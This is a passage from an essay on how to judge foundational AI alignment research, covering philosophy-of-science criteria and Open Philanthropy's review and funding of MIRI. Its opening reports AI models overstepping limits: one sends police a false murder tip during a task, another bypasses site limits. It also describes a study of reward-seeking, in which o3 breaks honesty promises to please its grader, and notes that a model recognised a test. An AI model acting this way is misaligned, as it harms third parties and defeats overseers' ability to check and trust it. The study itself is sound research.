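Even so, people outside the company could wait a long time to hear about a failure. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while making up and carrying out tasks for randomly chosen web pages, as Anderson reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). Anthropic told the police almost twelve weeks later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received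 "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

Anthropic looked for the source of Mythos 5's tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and found no single root cause. But more alignment training reduced this bias on a separate test. Developers can therefore reduce a failure without a theory of it, which is evidence against the claim that understanding has to come first. They still don't know what other failures might have the same cause. Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations in response to the incidents it reported in October, as Southern notes in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). That prevents similar accidents in those tests whether or not anyone understands the model's behaviour.

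All of these failures involved actions that people could recognise as wrong once they saw them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied reward-seeking, a failure that can look exactly like good behaviour. A reward-seeking model does what it believes its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) will reward, so it acts just like an aligned model as long as the grader rewards what developers want.

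To tell an aligned model from a reward-seeking one, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model on different invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish the task. An aligned model should do what the leadership prefers, while a reward-seeking model should do what the grader rewards.

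Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Later versions also tended to side with the grader more across 14 coding tests. These versions had no safety training, so the results don't show how often a released model would do the same.

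The researchers trained the beliefs into the model because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested if the prompt tells it what the grader prefers. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between user and grader as a test and sided with the user. A simpler experiment could have made such a model look aligned.

This study supports part of each side's argument. As Dewey expected, researchers found a serious problem in a system that was far from superintelligent. But they found it because they already had a hypothesis and designed an experiment around it. By 2019, years before this experiment, alignment researchers had described models that behave well in training for the wrong reasons. That earlier work is a good example of deconfusion helping people recognise a failure they might otherwise have missed, and it did not require a complete theory of how an ideal agent should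 reason.

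## Criteria for telling productive foundational work from unproductive

By 2019, alignment researchers had described models that behave well in training for the wrong reasons, but nobody could yet test the idea on a capable model. People who fund or choose foundational work are usually in this position, because they have to judge a new programme before it has results. The essay *What Should We Do in Science? On Pursuitworthiness* points out that a programme can't have much success before anyone has developed it. A rule that rewards only past success would therefore exclude almost everything new.

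### Believing a theory and pursuing it

In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished two questions scientists ask about a theory, whether the evidence is good enough to accept it and whether it deserves further work. Philosophers now call the latter pursuit-worthiness.

Researchers can have good reason to pursue an idea without having good reason to believe it. Cabrera argues in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit* that a scientist can sensibly work on ten rival hypotheses to find out which is right, even though nobody can rationally believe all ten at once. Physicists work on both general relativity and quantum mechanics, although the two contradict each other in their present forms. People can also pursue an idea that is still too vague to be true or false, as much of agent foundations is.

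Probability alone is a poor guide to what to pursue. On the traditional view, Newton's theory of gravity implies both Galileo's law of falling bodies and Kepler's laws of planetary motion. A theory can't be more probable than its own consequences, so

$$P(\text{Newton})\;\le\;P(\text{Galileo and Kepler})$$

Someone who always chose the more probable option would never prefer Newton's theory, even though it explains far more.

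Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, compare the choice to an investment, in which people weigh what they expect to learn against the cost. In a simple version, an agenda has a probability $p$ of succeeding, success is worth $S$, and failure would still teach researchers something worth $F$. The expected gain is then

$$pS+(1-p)F$$

Before physicists at the Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson in 2012, they expected to learn enough to make the search worthwhile whether or not they found it, so $F$ was large. In foundational AI safety work, $F$ is often small, because an agenda can fade away after ten years without anyone learning whether its central idea was wrong or its researchers ran out of time.

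Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, doubts that people can keep the question of whether a theory is probably right separate for long from the question of whether it is worth pursuing. He argues that the strongest reason to work on a theory is that it is probably right. But he makes an exception for fields that aim at something useful. Medical researchers looking for a cure may assess an approach only to decide whether to work on it, since their goal is a well-tested cure. Alignment is more like medicine than fundamental physics in this respect, so for most alignment theory, it is more useful to ask whether the work is worth pursuing.

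Researchers often judge by taste whether foundational work is productive. Dawid allows that a scientist without stronger arguments may choose what to work on by following a gut feeling or a sense that a theory is elegant. But nobody can measure these impressions, so they give other people little reason to agree, and a funder needs criteria that someone else can check.

### Solving a problem that rivals recognise

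Thomas Kwa takes his criterion from Kuhn's remark that a paradigm wins by solving problems the field already sees as acute. He doesn't think a paradigm forms when ideas spread until everyone settles on an average of them. He advises researchers to find out which problems other schools consider important, then use their own tools to solve them. He names Soares, Christiano, Leike, Dan Hendrycks and David Bau as examples of people whose schools they should try to impress.

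Before a project starts, a funder could ask members of each school of thought whether a solution would matter to them, then ask afterwards whether it changed what they do. This might work because, as a commenter on the forum post *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* says, people with very different theories can agree that something doesn't work more easily than they can agree on what it is. The test may suit alignment better than physics, because alignment researchers mostly share a goal and disagree about how to reach it.

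The Leyden jar would have failed the first half of this test. In the 1740s, only people who thought electricity was a fluid had much reason to try bottling it. Rival electricians would probably have seen little point in the project, but none of them could ignore the jar once it existed. Rivals are therefore better judges of finished results than of plans. Kwa partly allows for this, since he thinks researchers must first develop their own approach far enough to solve something with it.

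### Predicting something new

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who tried to reconcile Popper with Kuhn, judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. He held that each programme has a "hard core" of claims that its members refuse to give up, and a "protective belt" of assumptions that they adjust when evidence conflicts with the programme. A programme is progressive if these adjustments lead to new predictions and experiments confirm some of them, and degenerating if the adjustments only protect the core from contrary evidence.

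Critics cite string theory, which describes particles as vibrations of tiny strings, as an example of a theory flexible enough to survive failed predictions. Rovelli (2016) writes in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* that string theorists predicted CERN's collider would produce black holes and new particles, but neither appeared. Rovelli works on a rival theory, so he isn't a neutral judge.

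In alignment, the hard core might be the claim that sufficiently capable AI systems will seek power unless developers solve some difficult problem first. Current models have behaved better than some people who held this view expected. A defender who replies only that later models will be worse is making a repair. Hubinger's version is more progressive because he predicts trouble from a specific source, extensive training on long real-world tasks. Developers can look for signs of this well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

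Lakatos's test can also lead people to abandon a programme just before it improves. String theory began as a theory of the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together, and was replaced by a better one. In 1974, Joël Scherk and John Schwarz found that it might describe gravity instead, and it later became one of the largest programmes in theoretical physics. Whether or not string theory is right, someone who dropped it in 1973 would have missed the reason most physicists became interested in it. Lakatos accepted that people can rationally stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival has overtaken it. A funder can use his criterion to see that a programme is doing badly, but not to decide when to stop paying for it.

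### Clearing up a confusion

A theory can be valuable without predicting anything if it lets people state or answer a question they couldn't before. In 1928, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given statement in a basic system of logic is valid. Nobody could prove that there was no such procedure until someone defined exactly what a procedure was. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each supplied a definition and proved that no such procedure exists. The two definitions turned out to be equivalent.

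This is deconfusion at its best. The commenter who explained why rivals can agree on problems also gave this example, but added that one idea seldom clears up everyone's confusion at once because people start with very different concepts.

To apply the test, a reviewer could write down a question as people asked it before the work and as they can ask it now, then give both versions to someone outside the group and see whether that person could recognise a wrong answer. New vocabulary alone wouldn't pass, since researchers could replace "agent" with another word and still disagree about which systems it covers.

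A precise question can still be the wrong one. AIXI, an ideal agent that nobody has managed to apply to a real system, lets researchers ask precise questions about perfect reasoning, but the theory assumes the agent is separate from the world it predicts. A student who learned the theory first might not notice that this assumption leaves out one of the hardest parts of the problem.

### Explaining systems that exist now

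Daniele Oriti, who works on quantum gravity, suggests in *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) that in fields with little data, a community should favour theoretical work that brings a theory closer to testing. If a theory still doesn't connect with observations, even tentatively, after many attempts or a long time, the community should count that against it. This failure would show that the theory is less likely ever to make that connection, but not that it is false.

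Alignment theorists have more to observe than quantum gravity researchers do. A reviewer could ask them to explain something about an existing model that its engineers can't already explain. The explanation has to do more than describe the model in the theory's terms, because almost any system can be described that way after the fact. Nora Ammann, who has written about the philosophy of science of alignment, points to brains and societies as another source of evidence. They also behave intelligently, so a general theory of agency should explain something about them.

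Experiments on simplified systems don't always test the theory that inspired them. Oriti describes this problem in quantum gravity, where researchers have built simplified models that make predictions. They often can't tell how these models follow from the full theories, so a failed prediction is only weak evidence against the theory behind the model. Similarly, a small experiment "inspired by" agent foundations tests the theory only if someone has shown that the theory implies the result.

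This criterion favours established theories over young ones. Rovelli notes that Kepler trusted Copernicus's theory before its predictions were better than Ptolemy's. A reviewer who judged each theory only by how well it explained the known positions of the planets would have told him to stick with Ptolemy. Another risk in AI safety is that a theory explains today's models through a feature that later systems won't have.

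### Leading to further good research

*Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* proposes asking whether a line of work is likely to lead to better ones. Its author recalls asking John Wentworth whether his "natural abstraction" programme, which explores the idea that many different minds would learn the same high-level concepts, was a good paradigm. Wentworth said it wasn't, but that it would probably lead to something closer to the right one. He guessed that the right one was three paradigms away.

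By that answer, a programme can be valuable even if all its current results are eventually replaced, but its value depends heavily on later steps. As a made-up example, if three steps each independently had a 50% chance of succeeding, all three would succeed only 12.5% of the time.

The best evidence of fertility comes from people outside the original group who take up the new questions for their own reasons. Papers by members of the group are weaker evidence, since people can keep working on a theory without learning more about the world. Dawid makes this point against the suggestion that a physical theory is more likely to be right if it leads to a lot of new mathematics. A nineteenth-century mathematician could have found worlds with many dimensions fertile precisely because they went beyond what seemed physically realistic. Research on ideal agents with unlimited computing power carries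 the same risk, because there is always another theorem to prove.

### Naming what would sink the agenda

Another commenter on the same post asks whether the value of a line of research depends on its researchers being right about many things, or whether much of that value comes from finding out where they are wrong. The second kind of research has a larger $F$ in the earlier formula. Researchers can increase $F$ by stating in advance which assumptions their agenda needs and what would show that one of them is false.

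Christiano named the two assumptions that the Alignment Research Center's plan depends on and said how soon people might learn that the plan had failed. This fits Oriti's view that criteria for untested theories should help researchers challenge their trust in a theory instead of giving them reasons to trust it.

Lakatos might have objected, because his hard core consists of the claims that researchers protect while a programme develops. An early test can lead people to reject a good idea. If the Earth moves around the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Astronomers looked for this shift and couldn't find it, which counted against Copernicus, but the stars were much farther away than people had assumed. Nobody measured the shift reliably until 1838, almost three centuries after his book appeared. A sensible compromise is to let a failed test affect how much money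 and time an agenda gets, without treating it as proof that the idea is wrong.

Researchers can also abuse this criterion by naming only conditions they expect to meet. A reviewer should therefore ask rival researchers which assumption they doubt most, and check whether it is on the list.

### Trusting a theory before anyone can test it

The criteria so far mostly help people decide what to pursue. Dawid goes further and argues that scientists can have good reason to think an untested theory is probably right. He developed three arguments to explain why many physicists trust string theory:

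- **No alternatives.** Scientists have searched hard and for a long time for another solution to the same problem and haven't found one.
- **Track record.** Earlier theories in the field that met similar conditions tended to succeed.
- **Unexpected explanations.** The theory turns out to explain things that nobody designed it to explain.

All three observations support a theory indirectly, by suggesting that only a few theories could fit the facts. If so, it is more likely that future data will support the one scientists have found.

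Dawid doesn't think this can replace experiments. He says that no argument of this kind has ever been conclusive in any science, and that none of the three is strong enough alone. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023), which applies them to the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, likewise requires at least two together.

The first argument depends on how thoroughly people have searched. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a theory has no good alternatives and that it has many. If there are none, nobody will find one. If there are many, let $q$ be the chance that researchers miss them all. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that there are no alternatives is

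$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5q}=\frac{1}{1+q}$$

A thorough search, with $q=0.1$, raises it from 50% to about 91%, while a brief one, with $q=0.9$, raises it to only about 53%. These numbers are invented, but agent foundations is closer to the second case. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems partly because few other people were working on them, so the lack of rival theories is weak evidence.

Even a long search can mislead people if they all look in the same place. Rovelli notes that supporters of string theory call it "the only game in town", and that supporters of its rival, loop quantum gravity, say the same of theirs. Each group is right under its own assumptions. Oriti concludes that a field should deliberately develop competing theories. This would also test the argument from unexpected explanations, because a rival built on the same general principle might explain the same surprising facts.

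The track-record argument is familiar in AI safety. Soares used a version of it when he compared MIRI's work with that of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. Oriti objects that a list of successes doesn't establish a success rate. To establish one, historians would have to count the theories that looked equally promising and failed, and show that the features in question were why people supported the successful theories.

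A track record can also support a narrower claim than the one people want to make. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) finds that "naturalness", the idea that a good physical theory shouldn't need finely tuned constants, has a real track record, but that the record supports only the part of the idea that already had independent justification. Soares's comparison has the same limit, because Bayes's rule covers only one part of reasoning.

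Cabrera suggests a more modest use for Dawid's arguments, as reasons to keep working on a theory. If people have only one or two ideas for solving an important problem, they should probably pursue them even if they haven't searched well for alternatives. This use fits agent foundations better than Dawid's own does. It also keeps a distinction that Rovelli thinks Dawid blurred, between theories that look promising and theories that people can rely on. Rovelli writes that no sensible person would entrust her life to a prediction of string theory. If developers ever used an alignment theory to justify running a superintelligence, they would be asking people to entrust their lives to that theory.

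### Norms for documenting research

Ammann's series *Thoughts in Philosophy of Science of AI Alignment* examines what kind of problem alignment is and which research strategies look promising under which assumptions. It is a loose collection of ideas and doesn't set rules, but it can help in choosing a criterion because Ammann sorts the products of conceptual research into four kinds: clearer concepts, descriptions of how AI could cause a disaster, accounts of the behaviour developers should aim for, and full proposals for alignment. Deconfusion is a natural test for a concept, a description of a disaster should predict some early signs, and a full proposal should list its assumptions.

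Ammann expects researchers to use each of these products to correct the others. For example, someone who tries to use a definition of agency in an alignment proposal may find that it doesn't fit. Theorists can make this kind of check without waiting for a superintelligence.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, offers actual rules. He proposes eight norms, mostly with experiments in mind. Some carry over to theory better than others:

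| Norm | What it could mean for a theorem |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish every definition and proof; registering a plan in advance adds little |
| Full reporting | Describe the approaches that failed |
| Claims in proportion to evidence | Separate the theorem from the claim that it matters for safety |
| Independent verification | Ask another group, or proof-checking software, to check the proof |
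| Lasting research materials | Keep a stable copy of the paper and any formal proof |
| Organised scepticism | Pay critics to look for counterexamples |
| Accounting for uncertainty | List the assumptions and what would refute them |
| Relevance to decisions | State which decisions the result does not support |

(Navaie calls the last norm "epistemic hygiene" in one place, where it mainly asks researchers to label speculation and look for bias.)

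A proof check is easy to request but may miss the weak point. A foundational result in AI safety is more likely to fail because it is irrelevant to real systems than because its proof contains an error. The norms on claims and uncertainty suit theory best, because they cover the argument linking the theorem to a risk.

Navaie sets lighter requirements for early conceptual work, where researchers should label conjectures, keep a list of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. These requirements are reasonable for a new idea, but a conceptual argument can steer a research agenda for ten years and still face nothing stricter. The next tier, which requires full reporting and material for replication, covers *empirical* claims that steer agendas.

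There is little evidence yet on how the norms work for theory. Navaie tested his scoring system on eight influential papers, none from agent foundations. A second person scored only three of the eight, and the two scorers agreed on 83% of scores. All eight papers scored zero on accounting for uncertainty, one of the norms that theory needs most. In a separate pilot, nine of ten papers discussed their limitations in prose, so authors admit uncertainty but rarely set it out in a form others can check.

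Perfect scores wouldn't show that a project was worth doing, because the norms are meant to make claims easier to check and challenge. A researcher could document a theorem flawlessly even if the theorem had no use.

### The criteria applied to logical induction

Logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, is a good test case because its mathematics is sound and its usefulness is in dispute.

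| Criterion | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Solves a problem that rivals recognise | Partly | People had known of the problem since at least 1950, but alignment researchers outside agent foundations rarely treat it as urgent |
| Predicts something new | In mathematics only | Ten desirable properties followed from two, but the theory has made no confirmed prediction about a real AI system |
| Clears up a confusion | Yes | Researchers can now say exactly what it means to reason well about claims they haven't had time to prove |
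| Explains existing systems | No | Nobody has used it to explain how a current model behaves |
| Leads to further good research | Unclear | It left sharper questions, such as how to reason about impossible events, but their value for safety is also in dispute |
| Names what would sink it | No | The hope that it will one day help justify practical methods has no deadline or test |

Logical induction does best on deconfusion and fails two criteria outright, because it doesn't explain existing systems or specify what would refute it. Supporters and critics can agree on how it does on each criterion and still disagree about the work as a whole if they differ on which criterion matters most. Dawid's argument from unexpected explanations also favours the theory to some extent, since Garrabrant and colleagues derived far more properties than they built in. This is a reason to trust the theory as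 an account of good reasoning, but it isn't evidence about whether developers need such an account to make AI safe.

The age of the work should also affect how much weight each criterion gets. In 2016, it would have been unfair to expect a new theory to explain real systems, and its success at deconfusion was a good reason to continue. Ten years later, Oriti's criterion counts for more. He doesn't say how much time a theory should get, but researchers now have far more capable models to try this one on than when it appeared. A funder considering more work on it could reasonably ask for one concrete attempt to apply it to such a model, with failure defined in advance.

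## What happened when a funder reviewed MIRI's research

In 2016, before MIRI had written up logical induction, the funder Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Its staff found MIRI's research especially hard to assess, so they organised a review, then published a summary of their reasoning and most of the reviews of the finished papers.

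### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent results and received five, all on highly reliable agent design (HRAD). Four were about logical uncertainty and one about how a system can reason about systems like itself. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because a larger grant would pay for more new staff. This also avoided older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, who was by then one of Open Philanthropy's advisors.

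The review had five steps:

1. Eight outside academics (seven computer science professors and a graduate student) assessed the four written results. According to emails in Soares's *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), their job was to judge the arguments, novelty, difficulty and significance for understanding reasoning.
2. Two of four technical advisors (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) also read each paper. They judged how far it advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more results like it would reduce the risk from AI.
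3. Daniel Dewey and Christiano reviewed the fifth result, logical induction, after a presentation. MIRI had asked the funder to keep it confidential.
4. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and why it might matter.
5. The advisors and the staff responsible for the grant met for a day to compare their impressions.

They wanted to know how relevant the agenda was to reducing risk, and how much progress MIRI had made on it.

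### The verdicts

The advisors generally didn't believe that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial. Some thought it could help but expected progress to be difficult. The advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did) within 20 years.

On progress, reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisors compared the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and thought a supervised student would do substantially more. The comparison was unflattering because MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, although the five results were only part of its output.

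The exception was a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. They imagined a program that replaces itself with a new version only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. Gödel's theorem stops a proof system from proving its own consistency, so they built a tool for a chain of versions, each of which can check the next. Each added version requires a stronger assumption about the existence of very large infinite sets. The outside reviewer estimated in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.

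One advisor also found this paper impressive but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. He expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only when it helps, so he doubted they would ever face this problem. A second advisor was also sceptical that the problem was real, but rated the paper about as promising as other safety proposals.

Reviewers thought less of the other two papers covered by the published reviews. "Inductive Coherence" gives a way to assign probabilities to unproved claims that respects the logical relations between them. An advisor objected that it guarantees only what a system will believe eventually. A system could be certain of something it hadn't proved and still meet the definition, as long as more computation would correct it. He preferred work like double Q-learning, which fixes a tendency of a popular training algorithm to overestimate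 how good its situation is. Soares agreed that such work was valuable but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI.

"Asymptotic Convergence" is about learning to predict the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. One reviewer thought an expert could reproduce it in a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. Another said a competent graduate student would need a day or two. The first reviewer found gaps in the proof, and MIRI published clarifications.

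That reviewer also asked why MIRI hadn't used a standard method that gives more weight to predictors with better records. The paper includes an example designed to show that this method fails. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, uses the result as the answer to a long run of questions, and reveals it only at the end. The best forecast for the next run is a 50% chance of heads. But if the coin landed heads, a predictor that always predicts heads now has an excellent record, so the standard method gives it more weight. Soares had reason to think that even a careful reviewer could miss the point of the work.

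### What MIRI had predicted

Soares sent Open Philanthropy his forecasts before the reviews began. They included the chance that outside reviewers would call each paper "good" rather than "meh" or "bad".

| Paper | Chance of "good" | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on self-reference | 10% | Impressive |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | Not very interesting |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 8% | Added little |
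| "Optimal Predictors" (a draft) | 25% | Very mixed |

He gave the lowest chance but one to the paper that did best. But if each paper received a single verdict and the verdicts were independent, his numbers implied that the chance of at least one "good" was

$$1-(0.90\times0.80\times0.92\times0.75)\approx50\%$$

One success out of four was therefore about what he should have expected. He also correctly predicted that reviewers would complain about missing simplifications in "Asymptotic Convergence". He would have been "quite surprised" by serious technical flaws, so the gaps in the paper's proof count against him.

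MIRI also made a broader prediction that is harder to score. It expected reviewers to be unimpressed, whether or not it had made progress, unless they had much more time to discuss the work. If so, poor reviews were weak evidence about the research. Yudkowsky had gone further in comments written before the reviews. He expected methods that developers could use to have very simple cores that reviewers would think they could have come up with themselves, and he took difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused. On this view, a reviewer who finds the mathematics easy or hard has given no reason to doubt its value.

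Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative, apart from the long conversations it was already having. Those conversations also went badly. Soares later said he had wrongly assumed that Dewey understood him, until a write-up by Dewey revealed many misunderstandings. He also thought Open Philanthropy had misread his low forecasts as discounting only the outside reviews, when he meant that the papers themselves were weak evidence about MIRI's output. A critic replied that Dewey had given MIRI about as fair a hearing as it could hope for. He thought it more likely that the research wasn't very good.

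The choice of advisors somewhat supports MIRI's side. According to MIRI (2016), all four had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which sets out a rival agenda based on machine learning. They were well qualified, but they had already decided that a different kind of research deserved their time. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

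Soares traced most of the dispute to two other questions, neither of which anyone could settle by reviewing a mathematics paper. He thought alignment would be much harder without a principled understanding of how a system reasons, and that basic research could more easily change which kind of advanced AI people build first.

### Why Open Philanthropy paid anyway

Open Philanthropy turned down the larger grant and gave $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. Its staff thought they could have justified any amount from zero to $1.5 million a year.

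The funder's first reason for making the grant was that it doubted its own verdict. Few people were clearly qualified to assess the work, and MIRI had studied the subject for years while almost nobody else did. If the research was better than it looked, other funders would probably overlook it. The funder also expected the grant to bring more people and a wider range of approaches into the field, and hoped that MIRI's new machine learning agenda would go better.

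Open Philanthropy also had reasons for funding MIRI that were unrelated to the five results. MIRI had written about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, and the advisors and staff generally agreed that it deserved some support for this. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy also wanted the size of the grant to show that it saw substantial value in MIRI without fully endorsing it.

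Apart from its reservations about the research, the funder thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment, and it worried about MIRI's lack of experience with machine learning. It planned a deeper reassessment in two years, when MIRI would probably need a stronger case for the research, impressive results from the new agenda, or some other new benefit.

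### How Dewey reached 10%

In 2017, Dewey gave his own estimates, starting with a chance of about 25% that HRAD would apply to early advanced AI. Much of that 25% came from the possibility that such AI wouldn't resemble today's machine learning.

He then lowered his estimate because HRAD had few strong advocates among AI researchers. He expected a reasonable number of them to recognise good basic science, even if its style was unfamiliar. He ended up with about a 20% chance that a mature version of HRAD would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research.

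Dewey gave two reasons to doubt that researchers ignored MIRI because it worked outside universities and wrote in an unusual way. First, reviewers had generally described the papers accurately and praised some of the work, which they would have been less likely to do if they had misunderstood or disliked MIRI. Second, researchers elsewhere had taken up other topics that MIRI had proposed, such as how to specify human values and how to build systems that accept correction. If MIRI's reputation and writing style had put people off, they should have avoided those topics too.

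But Dewey thought MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, even though few professional philosophers supported it. He blamed communication and social factors for the lack of support, because a few philosophers who had studied the work seriously thought well of it. A lack of advocates is weak evidence against research that few people have examined closely. For HRAD, Dewey relied mainly on the four advisors, who had examined it closely.

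Comparing HRAD with other research lowered Dewey's estimate the most. He was about 75% confident that it was more promising to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to check with people in unfamiliar situations. If that work succeeded, HRAD would have little to add, so he lowered his estimate to about 10%. Wei Dai objected that the alternative, largely Christiano's idea, might look better only because fewer people had tried to criticise it.

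Some thoughtful people at MIRI were much more optimistic, and Dewey thought there was more than a 1% chance that their views were closer to the truth than his. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size to keep testing the idea, and was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to grow.

### One favourable review and a larger grant

A few months later, in October 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) calls the grant by far the largest contribution MIRI had received.

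The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It was still sceptical that the research was valuable because of its advisors' views, but it now had a more solid case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

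This is the reverse of Dewey's argument about advocates. How much weight one enthusiastic expert deserves depends on how many experts the funder might have asked. If, hypothetically, each expert had a 10% chance of being excited by work that would lead nowhere, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of 20 experts would be excited by it. The reviewer's standing makes a fluke less likely, but excellent mathematicians can admire a theorem that has no bearing on safety.

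In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2.65 million over two years, although its view of the advantages and drawbacks had changed little. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy reports giving a further $7.7 million in 2020. Including the initial $500,000, the four grants came to about $14.6 million.

### What became of the research

MIRI had begun to change direction before the larger grant. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017) reported that its staff gave more weight than before to advanced AI arriving before 2035 and resembling current machine learning. That scenario was close to the one in which Open Philanthropy's advisors thought HRAD would help least.

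The same update includes Soares's scores for MIRI's progress, from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), based on the largest technical result in each area:

| Area | 2015 predicted | 2015 scored | 2016 predicted | 2016 scored | 2017 predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and world-models | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
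| Tolerance of error | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Specifying values | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

He gave logical uncertainty the top score for both years the funder's review covered, although the advisors thought MIRI had made relatively limited progress. MIRI did worst on tolerance of error, which includes problems like the off button. Progress was easiest where the mathematics was well developed, as Soares and Fallenstein had expected when they chose their problems.

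From 2017, MIRI's main effort was a search for new ways to build AI that people could align, without the training methods behind modern neural networks. MIRI kept much of this work private, partly because publishing it might speed up AI development. Outsiders could not have done a review like the one in 2016 on the private work, and MIRI's grants grew while much of its research was unpublished.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. The research was also moving too slowly for the time MIRI thought it had left. This failure doesn't directly confirm Open Philanthropy's 2016 verdict, which was about earlier work on agent foundations. That work had continued on a smaller scale and led to new models of what an agent is and of how to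 reason when none of one's hypotheses is true.

A few years later, MIRI stopped treating research as its top priority. Bourgon (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the field had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI". GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, and policymakers had been more receptive to warnings about extinction. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said it had more hope of governments agreeing to halt frontier AI development than of anyone solving alignment in time. One staff member dissented, arguing that MIRI still had the most to offer through research in the longer run.

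The change ended MIRI's agent foundations team. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) described losing his job and looking for grants to continue his research. Scott Garrabrant, who led the work on logical induction, and others also left to work independently.

### Which forecasts held

The advisors' forecast about deep learning looks good so far. Ten years into their 20-year period, deep learning has produced agents that can work alone for more than a day, and nobody has used HRAD to make one safer. People can still dispute whether these systems count as transformative, and the period runs until 2036.

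Reviewers did worse at predicting what the mathematics would lead to. One of them didn't expect "Asymptotic Convergence" to lead to significant future work. But MIRI's researchers had found that the simple methods in that paper and in "Inductive Coherence" didn't fit together, and their attempts to combine the advantages of both produced logical induction. Soares had told Open Philanthropy that the two papers were interesting because of how they related to each other. He was right, and outsiders who read each paper separately were unlikely to see this.

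Dewey's 10% is much harder to check. Suppose a supporter of HRAD had given it a 50% chance of being very helpful. HRAD hasn't helped, but even if that were final, it would favour Dewey's estimate over the supporter's by only $0.9/0.5=1.8$ to 1. His estimate also assumed that HRAD would reach a high level of maturity, which it never did. MIRI moved most of its effort elsewhere within a year of the review, so nobody learned what ten more years of well-funded work would have produced.

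MIRI's change of strategy doesn't settle the matter either. MIRI's leaders stopped working on HRAD because they thought the field had too little time, though someone who thought HRAD was irrelevant would also expect MIRI to abandon it eventually. The leaders still believe that people understand far too little to align a superintelligence, and they could be right about this even if HRAD was never going to supply that understanding.

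## How far experts agree, and how funders act on disagreement

In 2016, Open Philanthropy's view of MIRI's research came largely from eight outside academics and four advisors. Nobody knows whether twelve other qualified people would have reached the same view. Studies in which several experts separately judge the same work give some idea of how much such a review depends on who takes part.

### Grant review in other sciences

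In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American medical research. On average, two ratings of the same application were no more similar than ratings of different applications. Reviewers also didn't agree on how to turn a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score.

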